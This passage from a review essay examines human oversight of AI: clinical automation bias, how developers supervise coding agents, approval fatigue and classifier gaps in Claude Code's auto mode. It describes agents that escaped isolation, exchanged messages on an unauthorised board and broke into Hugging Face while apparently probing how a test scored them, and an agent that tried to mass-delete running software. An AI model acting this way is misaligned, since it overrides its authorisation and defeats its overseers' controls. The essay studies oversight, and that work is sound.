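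*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that supports confidence displays. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in the advice for three of them. Half the physicians also saw how accurately ChatGPT performed on medical tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

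Pharmer and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing people an aid's confidence did not help them avoid simulated ship collisions. The results may differ because the traffic light gave physicians information from three other models and so worked partly as a second opinion. The physician trial tested the light and the general accuracy figure together, so it cannot separate their effects.

The deliberate errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would in practice. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so the other models were unlikely to make the same mistakes. Language models can share natural mistakes, for example if they were trained on the same outdated guideline, and the light could then be green when the advice is wrong. A stronger test would use errors that ChatGPT made by itself and report how often a red or orange light led physicians to reject good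 advice.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. In a maze, for example, following a drawn route is quicker than finding one. For nurses, checking a prediction was no easier, because it meant assessing the patient again. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which primary care physicians and members of the public looked at images of skin. In some situations, explanations seemed to do more harm than good.

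Forced pauses have had less testing. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, one version of an AI aid asked people to decide before seeing its advice, and another made them wait for the advice. Such designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best. In a philosophical paper that reports no experiment, Jovchevski and colleagues argue for similar tools, including "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider a decision, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt the AI. A pause will not help reviewers much if they lack the knowledge to recognise the error.

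### Reviewing finished work

In most of these experiments, a person makes a decision with AI advice. Someone who supervises an AI agent often has a different job: reviewing a large amount of finished work to find the few mistakes in it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied this job in four workshops with small groups of psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

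Many participants tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and look for points it had awarded unjustly, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear description of their responsibilities, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, and contact with other reviewers. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of each approach but did not measure how many errors it caught. A preferred approach could still miss errors in the answers nobody looks at, so the next step would be to compare the approaches on grades with known mistakes.

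Controlled evidence is much scarcer on people who review AI-written code or an agent's plans than on clinicians. AI Frontiers mentions a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The experiment measured speed, not whether developers caught the AI's mistakes, but it suggests that their own impressions are a poor guide to how well they work with AI. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that audit code with the help of a conventional checking program defer to it too readily. It also tests several remedies meant for people on the models, including having them make their own decision first. This could help developers who want software to do part of the checking, but it cannot show how a human reviewer would perform.

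### From vignettes to practice

Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. These trials may underestimate what a physician can add, because the physician and the AI read the same text, whereas in a clinic the physician can also examine the patient, ask another question or notice that the patient looks ill. On the other hand, trial participants have few interruptions and know they are being studied, so they may check the AI more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

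The average results depend heavily on the error rate the experimenters choose. Errors in half the vignettes lowered the Pakistani physicians' scores by 14 points, or about 28 points per error. If the AI had been wrong in 2% of cases and each error had done the same damage, the average would have fallen by only about half a point. A hospital might not notice this, although the affected patients would be no better off. Each error could also do more damage, because people are more likely to miss rare faults.

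All these trials also used models that companies have since replaced. In Chanda and colleagues' benchmark tests, a version of CORA built on GPT-5 answered 93% of dermatology questions correctly, compared with 87.5% for the version that physicians saw in the reader study. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so they show only roughly how the reviewer's task changes. If physicians still corrected a third of the errors and spoiled a tenth of the correct answers, they would remove about two errors per 100 questions and add about nine. To improve on the newer version while correcting the same share of its errors, they would have to spoil less than about 2.5% of its correct answers.

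## Field evidence from AI systems in use

In the experiments on AI advice, people usually worked through prepared cases in a single sitting, which is too short a time to lose much skill or develop the habits of daily use. Researchers who study AI in ordinary use can observe these changes, but they seldom know how many mistakes people missed or how well those people would have done without the AI.

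### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres then used AI only on some dates, so the researchers could see how doctors who had become used to it performed without it. They compared performance without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

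| | Examinations | Examinations that found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, and suggested that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

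Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that some trials of these systems overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have already come to depend on it. After the centres introduced AI, the adenoma detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with it than without it, but even the rate with AI was lower than the same centres' rate a few months earlier, before they had AI.

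The results of the examinations with AI are also a reason for caution. A system that marks growths should make up for some lost vigilance, yet the detection rate with AI was 3.1 percentage points lower than in the earlier period, so something else may have changed. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one, and busier doctors may have had less time for each. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The study included no centres without AI, so it could not show whether detection fell elsewhere in the same months.

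Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times. If AI did cause the fall, a change in attention may explain it better than lost skill, because doctors who expect a marker to appear may search less thoroughly when there is none. Attention might recover within days if doctors stopped using AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by introducing AI at different centres at randomly chosen times and measuring performance in unaided examinations for a year or more. Mitchell and colleagues expect supervisors of AI agents to lose skill too, but these doctors were using AI to help with their own task rather than supervising it.

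### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers already supervise AI agents as part of their ordinary work. A coding agent can read a project's files, change them, run commands and test the result. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used such agents regularly. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

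- **Control in advance:** setting permissions and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Planning together:** drafting a plan with the agent and dividing the job into small pieces.
- **Live monitoring:** following the agent's actions and stopping it if necessary.
- **Review afterwards:** reading the code, running tests and asking for corrections.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied did very little live monitoring, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning. When they did look, they skimmed. They noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through seldom worked, and instead would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The researchers thought monitoring was rare because developers assigned small jobs that the agent finished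 quickly.

Review took more effort because developers found it hard to understand code they had not written, and whenever an agent corrected one problem, they had to check whether it had changed anything else. Many therefore took shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, accepting code that passed its tests, or skimming summaries. In unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

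These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some developers varied their effort sensibly. One read and approved every line for systems that other people relied on, while another let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. The interviews cannot show how many errors either approach let through. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, where generous resources may have made careful planning easier.

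*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) drew on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite it as evidence that such developers rarely accept whatever an agent produces and prefer to steer and edit its work. Developers who work this way can still leave an agent unattended for long periods. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 developers for about 40 minutes each as they used their usual agents on their own projects. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agents.

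Park and colleagues began with Sheridan's five stages of supervisory control: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. They added a stage called "Wait" because developers distinguished it from monitoring. While waiting, one developer would plan a different task, and another might watch YouTube. A third alternated between reading the agent's output and doing something else, and stopped the agent if anything looked badly wrong. Developers may pay more attention when researchers are watching, so they could look away more in normal work than they did in the 40-minute sessions.

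Park and colleagues also examined online discussions among developers. In an initial sample of 30 threads, they marked 366 passages about review, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. These counts measure what people wrote about, not how they spent their time, and the researchers had selected threads with many comments on supervision. The counts are still consistent with the interview finding that developers put much of their effort into the periods before and after the agent works. Some developers gave part of the review to other agents.

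### Right answers from wrong methods

Reviewing finished work is harder when a wrong method can produce a plausible result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) examines this problem in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks. It distinguishes three kinds of oversight: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it beforehand.

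In one example of auditing, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result was within the range the laboratory accepted. Similarly, if three flies moved at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second and an agent measured only the one moving at 10, it would report the correct average, but the method would probably fail on the next group. The team discovered the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

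In the monitoring example, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. If they did not, something was wrong with the data or the analysis. This check spares a scientist from reading every command, but it can miss other mistakes. The programming language MATLAB numbers list items from 1, while Python numbers them from 0. An agent that confuses the two can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look reasonable.

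For steering, the team debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Short instructions left the agent free to make unsuitable assumptions, while detailed ones took more work and risked giving away so much of the solution that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. In one small test, the agent did slightly better with the detailed instructions but cost more to run.

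The laboratory had unusually good conditions for oversight because its scientists knew roughly what the answers should be, kept detailed records and were looking for failures. Someone using an agent to discover something new has no accepted range of results to check against. The team did not watch the agents continuously, so the study provides more evidence about auditing and designing checks than about live monitoring.

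Ordinary users may also lack the time to examine the records. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. Passi and Singh want users to be able to select part of an answer and see the steps that led to it. They also want organisations to give supervisors enough time, and the authority to stop an agent. The fieldwork shows why these measures might help, but it did not test them. Samir Passi also co-authored the interview study and Mitchell and colleagues' paper, so the three are not independent assessments.

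### Approval fatigue

Some agents ask for permission as they work, so that users do not have to watch continuously. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention after repeated requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%.

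People who approve nearly every request may still be checking them. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous commands, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the requests, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. Users also rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do not approve everything automatically. But a developer may reject a plan because of a design preference, so the rejection rate for plans and the approval rate for requests measure different kinds of judgement.

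Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Asking more often can reduce oversight if it leads people to turn the requests off.

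To measure how well people check, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. The company also tested its "auto mode", in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow each action. The published counts give this comparison:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
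|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | **910** | **1,053** |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This difference is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Fatigue cannot fully explain the low overall catch rate, because testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

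The table also shows why a person may add little after an automatic check. If testers had reviewed only the commands that auto mode allowed, they would have caught 6 of 116, or about 5%, raising the overall share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses were independent of the classifier's. These counts are small, but they suggest that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

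The testers were not working on their own projects, so mistakes had no consequences for them, and they may have checked less carefully than a developer protecting a company's database. Anthropic sells the product and used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. In an earlier post, Anthropic acknowledged that automatic approval was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

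Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Another model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This favours auto mode, but both figures cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions at three times the rate of manually approved ones, for example, serious harm would be more common per session in auto mode. Users may also have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

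Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but false explanation cannot influence it. However, auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, which can produce the kind of late handover Bainbridge described.

### Do fewer approvals mean more monitoring?

People who stop approving an AI agent's every action may still supervise it by interrupting it. The Decoder reported on a study of Claude Code users that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

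Anthropic interpreted this as a move from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions supports that interpretation, but new users can also reject an action when the agent asks permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose an agent asks a new user about each of 100 steps, and the user rejects three and interrupts five. That user intervenes eight times, compared with nine for an experienced user who approves everything automatically. This suggests that total intervention may have changed much less than the interruption rate, although the comparison is rough because the rejection rate comes from Anthropic's later figures for all users.

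The change in approvals may also partly reflect the default settings. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that users started with manual approval and may have changed this setting as they became familiar with the product. It also reports that interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop could mean the agent improved or people checked it less.

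The interviews and observations suggest that only part of the effort moves to live monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues found little live monitoring, and Park and colleagues saw developers turn to other work while an agent was running. Developers seem to rely more on planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, with an occasional interruption in between. This approach works better for actions they can undo than for permanent ones, such as publishing a secret.

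None of this evidence shows whether people who approve less often also catch fewer errors. Anthropic's experiment compared people who approved individual commands with an automatic classifier, but it did not include people who watched the agent and interrupted it. A useful test would randomly assign developers either to approve each command or to watch and interrupt, plant harmless errors in their projects, and count how many errors each group stopped in time. The test would need to last for months, because people's habits may change after the agent has worked well for a long time.

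Outside researchers cannot easily run such a test on the existing records. In another study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Few others could collect so much data, but an average of fewer than two sessions per person is poorly suited to tracking how one person's checking changes. Anthropic also decides which results to publish. Its records show that somebody clicked "approve", but not whether they read the command or whether the code caused problems months later at a company that used it.

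### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was supervising the agents, discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that they were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them.

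*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) examined how the agents had coordinated. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

Nobody could have supervised this exchange by reading it as it happened, because one person would have needed almost 400 hours at 20 seconds per item. But even a single message between the isolated agents, regardless of its content, would have shown a supervisor that the isolation had failed. An automatic alarm for any such contact would have been a much better signal than the content of the messages, provided that someone received it and had the authority to stop the test.

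Stopping the agents could not undo the break-in. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause gave staff time to strengthen their controls, time they did not have during the attack. This supports Passi and Singh's argument that a pause button helps only if someone knows when to press it. One incident during a test cannot show how often supervisors lose track of agents in ordinary use, where people usually run fewer of them and give them different tasks.

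### A forecast about software outages

Agents can also be hard to supervise when their job is to keep other software running. In August 2026, the software engineer Boris Tane proposed that companies use AI agents as the first responders to outages. The agents would investigate and fix problems, and call an engineer only if they could not cope. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, responded in Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* with a forecast of how this arrangement would eventually fail:

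1. Some companies give agents permission to change live systems without asking.
2. The agents successfully deal with many outages, and people become used to leaving them alone.
3. A complicated fault occurs that the agents cannot fix, and their attempts make it worse.
4. People join late, and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed. They may have to fight agents that are still trying to repair it.

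The steps are Hochstein's, except for the remark in step 2 about people becoming used to the arrangement, which was added based on the research on complacency. After watching OpenAI's conference talk about the Hugging Face incident, Hochstein concluded that agents can pursue a goal in ways no human colleague would consider reasonable. He expects more capable agents to be harder to predict, because their behaviour will become more complex without necessarily becoming more human.

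This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no date or probability for it. The mechanism is plausible because each part of it has happened with older automation. MCAS, for example, kept moving the stabiliser against the pilots' corrections. The engineers in the STELLA report recovered from outages by comparing what each knew about the system, which would be harder if agents kept changing it during the discussion.

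Two weeks before the forecast, Anthropic described an incident in which an agent attempted damage on this scale. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The case supports Hochstein's concern about giving agents broad permissions, but auto mode's automatic check flagged the commands before they ran, and nobody had to rescue the system afterwards.

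Hochstein's scenario depends mainly on whether an agent recognises in time that it cannot solve the problem. Tane expects it to call a person when it does. Anthropic's limit of three blocked actions in a row would not guarantee this, because a harmful repair may consist entirely of actions that the classifier allows. A company could instead stop the agents after a fixed number of failed repairs, or as soon as the service gets worse, and keep a record of every change. It could also rehearse on a copy of its system with a fault the agents cannot fix. It would then measure how long they take to call an engineer and how long the engineer needs to work out what they have done.
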